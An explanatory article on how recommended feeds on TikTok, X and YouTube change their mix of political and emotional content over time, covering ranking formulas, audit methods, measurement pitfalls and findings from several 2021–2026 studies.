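# How recommended content changes over time: political, negative and positive posts and the signals behind them

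## What does it mean for a recommended feed to drift?

A recommended feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders separately for each account. Examples include TikTok's For You page, the For You tab on X (formerly Twitter), YouTube's suggested videos and part of the Facebook home page. Older social networks mostly showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. In 2016, Twitter began to rank its home timeline with machine learning instead. Habib and Nithyanand report in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (2025) that recommendations lead to 76% of the videos people watch on YouTube.

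A feed's content mix is the share of each kind of content among the items it shows. If three of every ten posts are political, the political share is 30%. Drift is a change in that mix over time. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) define it as a gradual change in the proportion of videos with particular characteristics. In a wider sense, drift also includes sudden changes, since a mix can change within a video or two. Calling a change drift does not imply a particular cause. A feed may become more political because the recommender has adapted to the user, creators are posting more politics, an election is under way, or the company has changed its rules.

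### How software assembles a feed

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X published in 2025 and found that each request starts by gathering a pool of about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. The rest are posts by strangers, which models select based on the viewer's interests and past behaviour. The main pipeline drops anything older than 48 hours, so a burst of election news can fill the pool and disappear from it quickly.

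A model then predicts what this viewer would do with each candidate. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X lists fifteen such actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, blocking its author and reporting it. The system combines the predictions into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability of an action and $w_i$ is the weight that X gives it. The weights are positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed.

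The weights can determine which post ranks first. Bekavac and Mayer report that in Twitter's 2023 documentation, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In an invented example, a joke has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235. A complaint about a new tax has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it ranks first with 0.04 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.58. If a reply counted the same as a like, the joke would score higher, by 0.105 to 0.06. The 2025 release does not include the weights X used, so outsiders can read the formula but can't work out which post comes first.

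Nothing in that formula refers to politics or anger. The 2025 code has a place for a label marking a post as left, right or neutral, but Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input in the release that uses it. Judging by the published code, political posts rise or fall in the ranking because of the behaviour they are likely to provoke.

YouTube's engineers described a slightly different calculation in 2016, which Habib and Nithyanand restate. The model estimates the probability that a user with history $U$, in context $C$, will watch video $i$ out of all the candidates $V$:

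$$P(i \mid U, C) = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot u}}{\sum_{j \in V} e^{v_j \cdot u}}$$

The vector $v_i$ is a list of numbers representing the video, and $u$ is a similar list representing the user and the situation, including the video now playing and the time of day. The product $v_i \cdot u$ is large when the two match. Dividing by the sum over all candidates turns the matches into probabilities, so a video's chances also depend on its competitors. If creators upload a thousand well-matched campaign clips, the probability of everything else falls, even for a viewer whose habits have not changed. When YouTube has no history for a viewer, it makes a contextual recommendation, which is based only on the situation.

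Most platforms gather and rank content in separate steps, although some deployed systems, such as the one in *LazUnirec* (2026), use a single model for both. Rules also adjust the ranked list. TikTok says in its public introduction to its system that it replaces videos too similar to their neighbours, for example because they use the same sound.

The system then adds the viewer's response to the account's history. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists among the inputs the number of likes a user gave to posts on a topic in the last 30 days and the posts the user shared in the last 180 days. The response also becomes training data for the model that serves everyone. *Monolith* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender built at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that trains on user feedback in real time. An account's feed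 can therefore change because of what its user did or what millions of other people did.

### Session, account and calendar

A feed can change along three clocks, and it is easy to take a change on one for a change on another.

The session clock counts items or minutes within one continuous period of use. Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, measure it as recommendation depth. The first video recommended after the starting video has depth 1, the next has depth 2, and so on to 50. The researchers opened every starting video in a fresh browser with no login, cookies or history, so YouTube had almost no data about the viewer. Their results therefore can't be carried over to someone who has used the app for years.

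The account clock starts when an account opens and runs in days of use or in items watched. Early on, the recommender has little data on the account, so it has to explore, which means showing items outside the account's known interests to learn more about it. Serving interests already found is called exploitation. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed viewing histories donated by 347 TikTok users and estimated that 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos exploited known interests. They inferred this from visible links, such as a hashtag shared with a video the user had liked earlier, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well such links capture TikTok's reasons for showing a video.

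A feed can look like it is drifting when the recommender is only exploring other content for a short time. Pecher and colleagues ran TikTok accounts that they had primed with US politics, and for most of the 15 days the feeds mostly showed videos that matched the accounts' interests. Towards the end of the third day, and again on the sixth, the share of matching videos dropped to about 20% before recovering. A researcher who stopped collecting data on day three could have reported that TikTok was steering these accounts away from their interests.

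Calendar time covers everything that happens whether or not a given account is in use, such as elections, wars, new creators, policy changes and retrained models. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments more than three and a half years later. They again used brand-new accounts, so the platform was older but the accounts were not. The original experiments had found that following a creator personalised the feed most. In the rerun, watching a video had the strongest effect, and following did not seem to work on TikTok's website.

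An account usually ages while the news changes. If researchers open an account on 1 September and observe it for two weeks, the account becomes two weeks older and the feed has two more weeks of news to draw on. Opening new accounts on different dates helps separate the effects of account age and news, as does comparing the feed with a second one observed over the same two weeks.

### Drift and amplification

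Amplification is the amount by which a ranked feed shows more of some content than a stated baseline. It is a level, so it can be high even in a feed that never changes. The classic measurement comes from *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological timeline, and this group served as the baseline. An amplification of 0% means that users with ranked timelines were just as likely as the chronological group to encounter a set of tweets, and 50% means they were 1.5 times as likely. The researchers calculated a single figure for each political party for April to August 2020, so the results cannot show whether amplification was rising or falling during those months.

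Two hypothetical feeds illustrate the difference. In Feed A, 30% of posts are political every week, compared with 20% in a chronological feed of the same followed accounts. In Feed B, the political share rises from 10% to 30% during an election campaign, while in its comparison feed it rises from 10% to 25%.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Political share, start to end | 30% to 30% | 10% to 30% |
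| Comparison feed, start to end | 20% to 20% | 10% to 25% |
| Amplification, start to end | 1.5 to 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Drift | 0 points | 20 points |
| Net drift | 0 points | 5 points |

Net drift is the change in a feed's mix minus the change in the comparison feed over the same period. Feed B changed by 20 percentage points and its comparison feed by 15, so its net drift is 5 points. Feeds A and B are both 30% political in the final week, so a single snapshot could not distinguish them. Compared with its baseline, Feed A even looks more politicised than Feed B, although its mix did not change.

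A feed can also have a net drift in points while its amplification ratio stays constant. Suppose ranking always multiplies the political share by 1.5, and an election doubles the share in the chronological feed from 10% to 20%. The share in the ranked feed then rises from 15% to 30%. That is a 15-point rise, compared with 10 points in the chronological feed, so the net drift is 5 points. It occurs because the same multiplier applies to a larger supply of political posts.

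Subtracting the chronological feed's drift from the ranked feed's has a weakness, because ranking can change the chronological feed too. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, point out that people may learn to write posts the algorithm rewards, and that users tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them. If ranking led creators to write angrier posts, both feeds would grow angrier. Subtraction would then remove part of the effect researchers were looking for, so a net drift of zero does not show that ranking had no effect.

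### Political, negative and positive content

Political content concerns government, elections, public policy or disputed social issues. Partisan slant is the side it favours. A post giving the opening hours of polling stations is political but has no slant, while a post calling one party a gang of thieves is both political and partisan. Milli and colleagues separate the two by asking readers first whether a tweet is about a political or social issue, then where it falls between far left and far right. The best-known result of Huszár and colleagues concerns slant. In six of seven countries, Twitter's ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. A feed could lean further right in this way while its total share of political content fell.

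The emotion a post expresses can differ from the emotion it arouses in readers. A football fan's furious post about a referee may delight supporters of the other team. When Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked timeline with the chronological one, the anger expressed in tweets was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked timeline, but the anger readers felt was only 0.27 higher. A standard deviation is a measure of the usual spread, here taken from the chronological tweets. Cakmak and colleagues measure only expressed emotion, using a language model to identify it from a video's title and transcript, so they could easily miss the emotion in a mournful song with a neutral caption.

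Negative content expresses anger, sadness, fear or grievance. Hostility is ill will towards a person or group, and toxicity is abusive or insulting language. A widow's account of her husband's last week is negative but not hostile. A gleeful post about the other side's election defeat is hostile, but software that scores only tone may well classify it as positive. Hostility can also be polite, as in an essay calmly arguing that a rival party's voters cannot be trusted with the vote. The essay would also be toxic if it called those voters vermin.

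Positive content expresses joy, affection, amusement or hope. Neutral content, such as a plain recipe, is not positive, and neither is some entertainment, such as horror clips and grim true-crime stories. If recipes replace many of the angry posts in a feed, the feed has less negative content but no more positive content than before.

### Two opposed expectations

One view is that ranking by engagement moves a feed towards anger and politics. Angry posts attract replies and shares, so a model trained to predict replies and shares will favour them, and each new response reinforces the prediction. Habib and Nithyanand draw an analogy with YouTube's history. Until 2012 the site optimised for clicks, which encouraged misleading titles and thumbnails. It then switched to watch time, which they think is also biased because people keep watching things that stir them up, including things they would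 not choose on reflection.

One could also expect the opposite, that recommendations lead towards popular entertainment. Most people don't want politics most of the time, and when a recommender has little data on a viewer, a widely liked funny video is a safer choice than a speech about tariffs. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) supports part of this reasoning with a simulation. Simulated users who followed recommendations blindly ended up with niche content. Those who chose according to their preferences consumed extreme topics less than they would have without a recommender, because they rarely picked such items and the system offered fewer of them. The simulation concerns extreme topics, so it doesn't show that ordinary politics must fade as well.

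The disagreement is largely about whose behaviour most influences the recommender's predictions. An account that lingers on angry campaign clips gives the recommender evidence for showing more of them, while an account with no history gets recommendations based on what other users like. Both expectations could hold on the same platform, since a ranked feed might show more anger than a chronological one on any given day and still become lighter with each video in a session.

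## How is drift measured within sessions, across days and between accounts?

Measuring drift requires records of the same feed from at least two points in time and an estimate of how the feed would have changed anyway. Platforms have both, but outsiders have to create the records by following recommendations, running their own accounts or asking users for their data.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
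|---|---|---|
| Logged-out chain | Change with depth for a viewer without a history | Drift over days of use |
| Seeded sock puppet | The response to a known history | How many real users behave that way |
| Language-model agent | The response to varied behaviour under fixed instructions | Drift caused by a user's changing tastes |
| Browser extension | What volunteers saw, recorded as they saw it | What they would have seen under another ranking |
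| Data donation | Months or years of past viewing | The content of posts deleted since |
| Randomised field experiment | The effect of a feed on real users | Effects that reach both groups, such as changes in what creators post |

### Software in place of users

A logged-out chain of recommendations, like those Cakmak and colleagues followed on YouTube Shorts, covers only a tiny part of what a viewer could have watched. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, found at least 40 recommendations beside each YouTube video, which gives about 10<sup>16</sup> possible ten-step routes. They followed five per crawl. The rule for picking the next video, such as always taking the first suggestion, therefore determines which few routes are sampled.

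A sock puppet account keeps its history, so researchers can follow it for days. Pecher and colleagues seeded their TikTok accounts by having each one search for, watch, like and bookmark at least 25 videos. After a day's wait, each account scrolled the For You page for up to an hour a day. It watched every video that matched its assigned interests to the end, liked it and bookmarked it, and skipped the rest after a second or two. Few people are that consistent, so researchers can use these accounts to learn how a recommender responds to an unusually clear signal, but not how many users send one.

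The platform may also ignore a sock puppet's actions. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their bots. The records suggested that in some scenarios the recommender had not used likes and follows. So an audit that finds no effect of liking may only show that TikTok ignored the bot's likes.

Language-model agents can choose how to respond to each post instead of following a fixed rule. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. Each account had one of 14 personas, which combined details such as age, education and home city with a political outlook taken from survey research. GPT-4o read each post together with the persona and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the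 replies or ignore it. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, four on the ranked feed and four on the chronological one.

Each agent has the same persona and instructions on day 24 as on day 1, whereas a real person's feed may become more political because the person's interests changed first. Setting the agent's political outlook in advance also avoids a circular comparison, because sorting real users into left and right by what they click partly reflects what the recommender offered them.

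Nobody knows how closely GPT-4o's choices match those of a person with the same profile. The instructions also pushed it to act on at least one in every five posts, and the time it spent on a post depended on how long the model took to respond. This timing could matter on X, where lingering on a post is one of the actions the ranking model predicts. The published results are mostly averages over the 24 days, so they measure amplification, although the same design could measure drift.

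### Records from real users

A browser extension can record a person's feed as they read it. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) used data from Horus, an extension that logged which tweets volunteers saw and whether they liked or retweeted them. Between October 2022 and January 2024, it recorded more than 16.7 million tweet views from a group that included 739 active Twitter users. The volunteers used their own accounts, with their existing histories. But they may differ from other users, and a desktop browser extension misses what they read in the phone app.

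In a data donation, users request their own history from the platform and give it to researchers, as TikTok users did for Vombatkere and colleagues. Donated histories can start before the study did, so they are one of the few ways outsiders can study drift over years. The causes of drift are hard to separate in either kind of record.

A field experiment deals with this by randomly assigning people to different feeds. The groups then have similar tastes and live through the same news, so a difference in drift between them comes from the feed. Twitter ran such an experiment by keeping 1% of users on a chronological feed. Platforms seldom run these experiments for outside researchers, who can sometimes run their own by altering the feed in volunteers' browsers.

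Differences in how much people scroll can complicate even a randomised comparison. In an experiment with Meta by Guess and colleagues (2023), which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti summarise, people who switched to a chronological feed used the platform significantly less. The two groups' content mixes therefore came from different amounts of scrolling, and the amount of scrolling can itself affect the mix.

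### Shares, ratios and slopes

The most direct measure is the share of a kind of content in each time bin. Pecher and colleagues split each daily hour into two 30-minute bins and divided the number of matching videos in each bin by the total number of videos in it. Short bins can show brief exploration that a daily average would obscure, but they contain fewer videos, so the share varies more by chance.

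A topic's share of items can differ greatly from its share of viewing time. If an account watches 15 political videos for 30 seconds each and skips 15 others after 2 seconds each, half of the videos are political, but they take up 450 of the 480 seconds, or 94%. A sock puppet that quickly skips unwanted videos also sees many more items in a half-hour of unwanted videos than in a half-hour of wanted ones.

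Pooling videos across accounts can show drift even when no account's share of political videos has changed. Suppose account A sees 900 videos in the first week, 10% of them political, and account B sees 100, 60% of them political. The pooled share is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. In the second week, A sees only 100 videos, B again sees 100, and each account's political share stays the same. The pooled share is now 70 out of 200, or 35%. The average of the two accounts' shares is 35% in both weeks. Morosini and colleagues average within each account first for this reason, while Pecher and colleagues add up the counts.

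To compare two kinds of content with each other, such as left-wing and right-wing videos, researchers can use a signed ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{A - B}{A + B}$$

The ratio is 1 when all the videos are of kind A, −1 when all are of kind B, and 0 when there are equal numbers of each. A ratio of −0.7 means 15% are A and 85% are B. Pecher and colleagues use a scale with these end points to measure both the balance between a polarising topic and cooking and the balance between two stances on a topic.

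The ratio leaves out everything that is neither A nor B. A feed with 400 left-wing and 100 right-wing videos out of 1,000 scores 0.6, and so does a feed with 8 and 2, so political videos could almost disappear from a feed without changing the ratio. The ratio also swings widely when there are few videos. With two left-wing videos and one right-wing video, it is 0.33, and replacing one left-wing video with a right-wing one changes it to −0.33.

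For change with depth, Habib and Nithyanand use a regression. They ran YouTube accounts that always picked the suggestion scoring highest on an assigned emotion, such as anger, and control accounts that picked at random. The equation, leaving out terms for the type of starting video, is:

$$R = b_0 + b_1\,\text{Depth} + b_2\,T + b_3\,(\text{Depth} \times T)$$

Here $R$ is how strongly the recommendations match the emotion, on a normalised scale, and $T$ is 1 for treated accounts and 0 for controls. The controls drift by $b_1$ per step, since both terms containing $T$ are zero for them, and the treated accounts drift by $b_1 + b_3$. So $b_3$ is the treated accounts' extra drift per step, or net drift expressed as a slope, and $b_2$ is the gap between the groups at the start.

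For anger, the estimates were 0.002 for $b_1$, 0.925 for $b_2$ and 0.005 for $b_3$. Over 100 steps, the controls' score would rise by 0.2 and the treated accounts' score by 0.7, widening the gap between them from 0.925 to 1.425. About two-thirds of the final gap was there almost from the beginning, so someone who compared the groups only at the end could mistake all of it for drift. The equation also assumes a straight line. If anger shot up in the first five steps and then levelled off, the fit would misrepresent part of that jump as a steady slope.

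A positive $b_3$ doesn't show why the recommendations changed. With each step, YouTube has more data on the account, but the account has also had more chances to reach a very angry video, which leads to angry suggestions whatever the account's history. Habib and Nithyanand say their regression can't separate the two, so they also had every account request recommendations for the same fixed set of videos at intervals. Because the videos were the same for every account, differences between the groups had to come from their histories.

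### Why a comparison account is needed

The fixed videos also show that measuring drift without a control group can be misleading. For videos that the researchers had selected at random, anger in the recommendations rose with a slope of 0.029 for accounts that preferred anger and 0.024 for the controls. More than four-fifths of the apparent effect of preferring anger therefore also occurred in accounts with no preference. For news videos, the slopes were 0.021 and 0.001, so almost none of the rise occurred in the controls.

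Controls can drift because the supply of videos changes, or because recommendations change with depth for every account. A chain that begins with an extreme video will also tend to reach milder ones by chance alone (regression to the mean). A second account with the same starting video and dates is subject to all three effects.

Two identical accounts don't get identical feeds, so researchers need to know how much they differ by chance. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of TikTok accounts that behaved identically, and used the videos that only one account in a pair received to measure this noise. Chandio and colleagues ran their YouTube crawls within seconds of each other, from one location. They measured the difference between crawls with different settings, then subtracted the difference between crawls with the same settings. Without that step, an auditor could attribute to a setting a difference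 caused by one of YouTube's own tests on its users.

An account that chooses videos at random shows what is recommended without a preference, but any consistent rule for choosing could have some effect. Habib and Nithyanand therefore included accounts that picked the videos whose transcripts had the highest proportion of the letter "h". Recommendations to these accounts scored 20% to 32% higher on that measure than recommendations to the random accounts, although only one of the four differences was statistically significant. The effect of an emotional preference is interesting only if it is larger than this.

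Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one instead measures what ranking adds. Morosini and colleagues had each account read both feeds, so differences between users can't explain the results. But likes in one feed may influence the other. The researchers expect this to make the feeds more similar, so their estimates are probably too low. X's ranked feed also contains posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison combines the effects of ranking and a larger pool of posts.

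### How labelling errors distort a trend

Nobody can read 80,000 videos, so software decides which ones are political or angry. Two error rates matter. Sensitivity $s$ is the share of truly political videos that the software labels political, and the false positive rate $f$ is the share of other videos that it labels political by mistake. If the true share is $p$, the measured share is:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

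A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would measure a true political share of 20% as 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%. It would measure a true share of 5% as 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%. If the true share fell from 20% to 5%, a drop of 75%, the measured share would therefore fall by only 58%. At the lower share, just over half of the videos labelled political would not be political. Even in a feed with no political videos, the classifier would label 5% of videos political.

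Constant error rates shrink a trend without reversing it. They multiply every change by $s - f$, here 0.85, so the true fall of 15 points is measured as 12.75. Researchers who know both rates can recover the true share with $p = (q - f)/(s - f)$.

Errors that vary with the content are more serious because they can create a false trend. Suppose 10% of a feed is political and the software detects 90% of those videos, and neither rate changes. At first the other videos are mostly recipes, and the software mislabels 1% of them as political. Two weeks later they are mostly courtroom clips, and it mislabels 10%. The measured political share rises from 9.9% to 18%. A comparison account doesn't correct this if its feed is still full of recipes, because the whole false rise then counts as net drift.

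Two studies give good reason to expect such variation. Pecher and colleagues found that giving GPT-4.1 a transcript of the audio raised its accuracy by about 2% for topic and 6% for stance. Labels are therefore likely to become less accurate if a feed moves from people talking to clips with only music. Morosini and colleagues found that ready-made classifiers for political and polarising content did poorly on posts from the election period, probably because they lacked the context. A classifier that misses new names and slogans will undercount political posts as a campaign intensifies.

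Testing the software in advance only partly solves the problem. Pecher and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 350 videos that they had found through searches and labelled by hand. Its topic accuracy was between 95% and 98%, with 98% for climate change, and all of the topic errors were false positives. If the climate test used the 50 climate videos, the 50 cooking videos and the 100 unrelated ones, the model mislabelled four of the 150 non-climate videos, a false positive rate of 2.7%. At that rate, eight accounts scrolling for 15 days should have recorded well over a hundred climate videos by mistake, but the eight accounts seeded only with climate change recorded six climate videos in total. The model evidently made far fewer such mistakes on ordinary TikTok videos than on the test set, but it could just as easily have made more. Hand-labelling a random sample from each period and each group of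 accounts would be safer.

GPT-4.1 also decided which videos the accounts should like. If it mistook some kind of video for politics, the accounts would like those videos, TikTok would send more of them, and the researchers would count them as political. Having different software or people label the final data would at least keep the same mistake from affecting both the likes and the final labels.

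### Why accounts are the unit

An audit with 8 accounts that each see 1,000 videos produces 8,000 labels, but it does not have 8,000 independent observations. Videos in one feed resemble each other because the same history led to them. The usual correction is the design effect, where $m$ is the number of videos per account and $\rho$ is the correlation between videos within an account:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\,\rho$$

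With $m$ = 1,000 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. Dividing 8,000 by 50.95 gives 157, so the 8,000 videos carry about as much information as 157 independent ones. For a political share of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Treating the videos as independent would give a margin of less than 1 point.

Collecting more videos from the same accounts barely helps. With 10,000 videos from each of the eight accounts, the sample would be equivalent to 160 independent videos, three more than with the original 8,000. Spreading those 8,000 videos over 80 accounts would make them equivalent to about 1,345.

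Stable differences between accounts matter less for drift, because an account that is always more political than the others by the same amount has the same slope. But accounts can also change at different rates. A simple solution is to calculate one slope per account, which gives eight slopes to compare in this example.

Morosini and colleagues allow for the similarity between days from the same account in their tests of age, gender and location. For amplification, they resample whole personas, since the 80 accounts that share a persona behave alike. Pecher and colleagues report p-values as small as 10<sup>−35</sup> from groups of four accounts. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The Mann–Whitney test they use can't produce a value below 0.029 when it compares four accounts with four others, so they must have counted bins or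 videos as independent observations. The differences may well be real, but they are much less certain than such p-values suggest.

### How the settings of an audit change its results

Researchers choose many settings for practical reasons, and some affect the findings. Chandio and colleagues tested several of these settings on YouTube, one at a time. Their sock puppets first watched 32 videos, either mainstream or obscure, and then a single starting video from which the crawl began. Replacing a mainstream starting video with an obscure one changed the average number of views of the recommended videos by 1.5 to 2.9 million, beyond the noise. Replacing all 32 earlier videos changed it by 0.8 to 1.8 million. The findings of a study with only a few starting videos may therefore reflect those videos more than YouTube's recommendations in general.

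Depth also made a large difference. Recommendations at the first level had 13.7 million views on average, compared with 6.0 million at the tenth. The effective number of channels, meaning the number of equally common channels that would give the same variety, fell from roughly 24 to 9. An audit of YouTube that stops after one step will therefore find more popular videos and a wider variety of channels than one that continues.

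Other settings seemed not to matter. A browser that kept YouTube's cookies got much the same recommendations as a logged-in account, and sock puppets that played only part of each video did as well as those that played more. These results could save auditors a lot of money, but they rest on only four crawls per setting. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between playing 50% and 25% of each video runs from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, so a sizeable effect is still possible. On TikTok, by contrast, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer strengthened personalisation.

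Session length and the number of followed accounts are hard to vary on a live platform, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti simulated them. They trained models on the Horus data to predict likes and retweets, then used them to build 15 days of ranked and chronological timelines for 6,363 real French Twitter accounts. For accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological timeline and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. People who follow many accounts always have plenty of new posts available, so ranking can move their timelines much further from chronological order. A sock puppet that follows 50 accounts would miss most of this difference.

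Longer sessions made the two timelines more alike. Volunteers' sessions had a median length of 30 tweets. With realistic session lengths, the ranked timeline had about 30% less variety of authors than the chronological one, but the difference would be 40% if an audit covered only the first ten tweets. The simulation had no feedback loop, so it shows the effect of users scrolling further down a list, not of the recommender learning from them.

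If political posts tend to score well, many will be near the top, and their share will fall as the user scrolls through a session, even if the software has learned nothing since the session began. For the same reason, an account's average mix can change if its sessions get longer from month to month.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. In the same simulation, ranking led to a 9.7% drop in the number of far-left users who saw at least one tweet by a member of parliament from La France Insoumise, a left-wing party. But it led to a 34.4% rise in the number of times such tweets appeared in those users' timelines. Huszár and colleagues used the first kind of measure, which counts people reached. Mosnar and colleagues likewise report that a different metric could lead to completely different findings from the same TikTok data, as could slightly different topics of interest. When they repeated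 some scenarios unchanged soon afterwards, the results held.

### What research interfaces leave out

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to public data. Most platforms do this through a research interface, or API, which provides posts and details about them. It doesn't provide a record of who saw each post, so it cannot replace a recorded feed.

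*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested how much of a feed researchers could recover through the platforms' research APIs. The researchers ran one sock puppet on Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, before and during the US election, and one on TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German election. The accounts collected more than 4,000 posts. Through the APIs, the researchers found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

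Some posts were missing because of the platforms' rules. For much of the study period, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the posts in the Instagram feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the limit to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Those limits would have excluded 11% and 2% of the posts, respectively. A researcher who tracked political content through the interface across one of these dates could see a sudden change only because smaller accounts had entered the data.

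Other posts had disappeared from the platform. By 4 March 2025, 79% of the non-political TikTok posts were still online, but only 54% of the political ones. This difference can create false drift in any study that collects posts after the fact, including one based on donated viewing histories. If 20% of a feed was political every week and posts from the early weeks survived at these rates, researchers would find a political share of only about 14.5% for those weeks. The feed would appear to have become more political.

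About 9.7% of the TikTok account's feed was counted as political, compared with about 41% of the Instagram account's feed, but the two figures measure different things and can't be compared directly. A language model scored the posts on both platforms, and the accounts liked those that scored highly, so the model's instructions affected both what appeared in the feed and what was counted as political. On Instagram, the model scored how closely a post related to US politics, the election or voters. On TikTok, it scored how far a video supported one party, the right-wing Alternative for Germany, so a Social Democrat's campaign speech about pensions would have scored zero.

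## Does political content fade or build up as an account is used?

Political content can grow to fill much of a TikTok account's feed or shrink to almost nothing, depending on what the account responds to besides politics. The best evidence comes from an audit by Pecher and colleagues, who ran 68 accounts with American locations. Besides US politics, they studied vaccination, climate change and the belief that the earth is flat, with cooking as a neutral topic for comparison. They also gave most accounts a stance, such as for or against vaccination.

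The accounts fell into three groups:

- The researchers seeded 32 accounts with 25 cooking videos and then 25 videos on one polarising topic. After three days they added 25 more on the polarising topic.
- They seeded another 32 accounts with 25 videos on a polarising topic only.
- They seeded the last four with 25 videos from each side of US politics.

The first 64 accounts ran for 15 days in September 2025, and the last four for nine days in January 2026. All of the first 64, including the 32 whose seeding included no cooking, watched, liked and bookmarked cooking videos as well as videos that matched their own topic and stance.

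### Three measures of drift

The researchers measure three kinds of drift. "Preference-aligned drift" is a change in the share of all videos that are about either the polarising topic or cooking. "Polarisation-topic drift" is a change in the balance between the polarising topic and cooking, and "polarisation-stance drift" is a change in the balance between the two stances on a topic. The last two measures are signed ratios.

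None of these is the political share of the feed. The paper's finding of no polarisation-topic drift for US politics means that politics kept its lead over cooking, but the feed could still have become much more political.

### Politics stayed while other topics faded

For the 32 accounts seeded only with a polarising topic, the results differed enormously between topics. Eight accounts had each topic.

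| Seeded topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days | Per account per day | Total for ten common hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 | 1.2 million |
| Vaccines | 126 | 1 | 22.3 million |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 | 0.6 million |
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 | 31.1 million |

At the start, only about 20% of the videos shown to the political accounts matched their interests. After the first day, that share rose quickly to 60–80% and stayed there, except during the brief exploration on days three and six.

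That range probably includes cooking, which made up about 25% of these feeds, because 80% politics plus 25% cooking would exceed 100%. Politics alone would then have been roughly 35% to 55%. The counts in the paper's appendix fit this reading, with 3,010 political videos out of 7,677, or 39%. The main text instead gives 5,117, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Political content built up in the first days and then levelled off. There may be a limit to how political a feed can become. Democracy Reporting International, a research organisation, cites a 2024 audit by Semenova, Degeling and Hess in which up to 80% of TikTok's recommendations matched preset interests. If TikTok keeps about a fifth of a feed for other material, users can't make the feed entirely political by liking posts.

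The other topics faded. Accounts seeded with climate change or vaccines saw mostly unrelated videos at first, and cooking videos gradually took over. Flat-earth videos increased until cooking videos overtook them after about five days.

Pecher and colleagues used the hashtag totals in the table to test whether the differences between topics came from how much was posted on each, and concluded that popularity could not be the only cause. Vaccines had about 70% of the hashtag total for politics but only a fortieth as many recommendations. Flat earth had the smallest total of all but was still recommended far more often than vaccines. This is a fair argument against popularity in general, but hashtag totals include everything ever posted. Vaccine hashtags could have many old pandemic videos and few new ones, and the audit did not measure how many videos on each topic were recent.

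Moderation may also explain why so few climate change videos appeared. While choosing search terms, the researchers often got a notice from TikTok instead of results when they searched for climate change. A general policy against misinformation would explain less, because it would be odd for such a policy to let through 735 videos on flat earth and only 6 on climate change when half of the climate accounts were used to seek videos that accept the science.

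### Competition from cooking

The accounts seeded with both cooking and politics ran in the same weeks as those seeded with politics alone, so the news was the same for both groups. The rule for liking videos was also the same. The main difference was that the mixed accounts had watched 25 cooking videos first. Cooking took over their feeds, and politics remained a small share. Another 25 political videos after the third day made hardly any difference.

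The recommender seems to favour whichever popular interest is established first. When politics was already ahead, cooking rose to about a quarter of the feed and then levelled off. Politics couldn't catch up when the order was reversed. The researchers interpret this second result as a rapid shift towards neutral and safe videos, but add that cooking's popularity may be responsible. Their hashtag total for cooking was 177.6 million, nearly six times the total for politics.

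The design also strongly favored cooking. Recipes are common on TikTok, so even an account with no cooking history will see some while the recommender is exploring. These accounts then gave each recipe the strongest possible response. According to the appendix, each climate account received about 150 cooking videos, so by the end it had liked around six recipes for every climate video. A recommender that simply followed the likes would also have moved to cooking, without any policy of suppression. To separate suppression from competition, the researchers would have needed climate and vaccine accounts that skipped recipes.

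The four accounts seeded with both political sides ignored cooking videos. Matching videos made up most of their feeds, but the share slowly fell over the nine days as TikTok showed more unrelated material. Politics can apparently fade a little even when an account likes every political video and nothing else. However, the evidence for this decline comes from only four accounts, and the September audit shows that exploration can appear and disappear within days.

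### What the accounts taught the recommender

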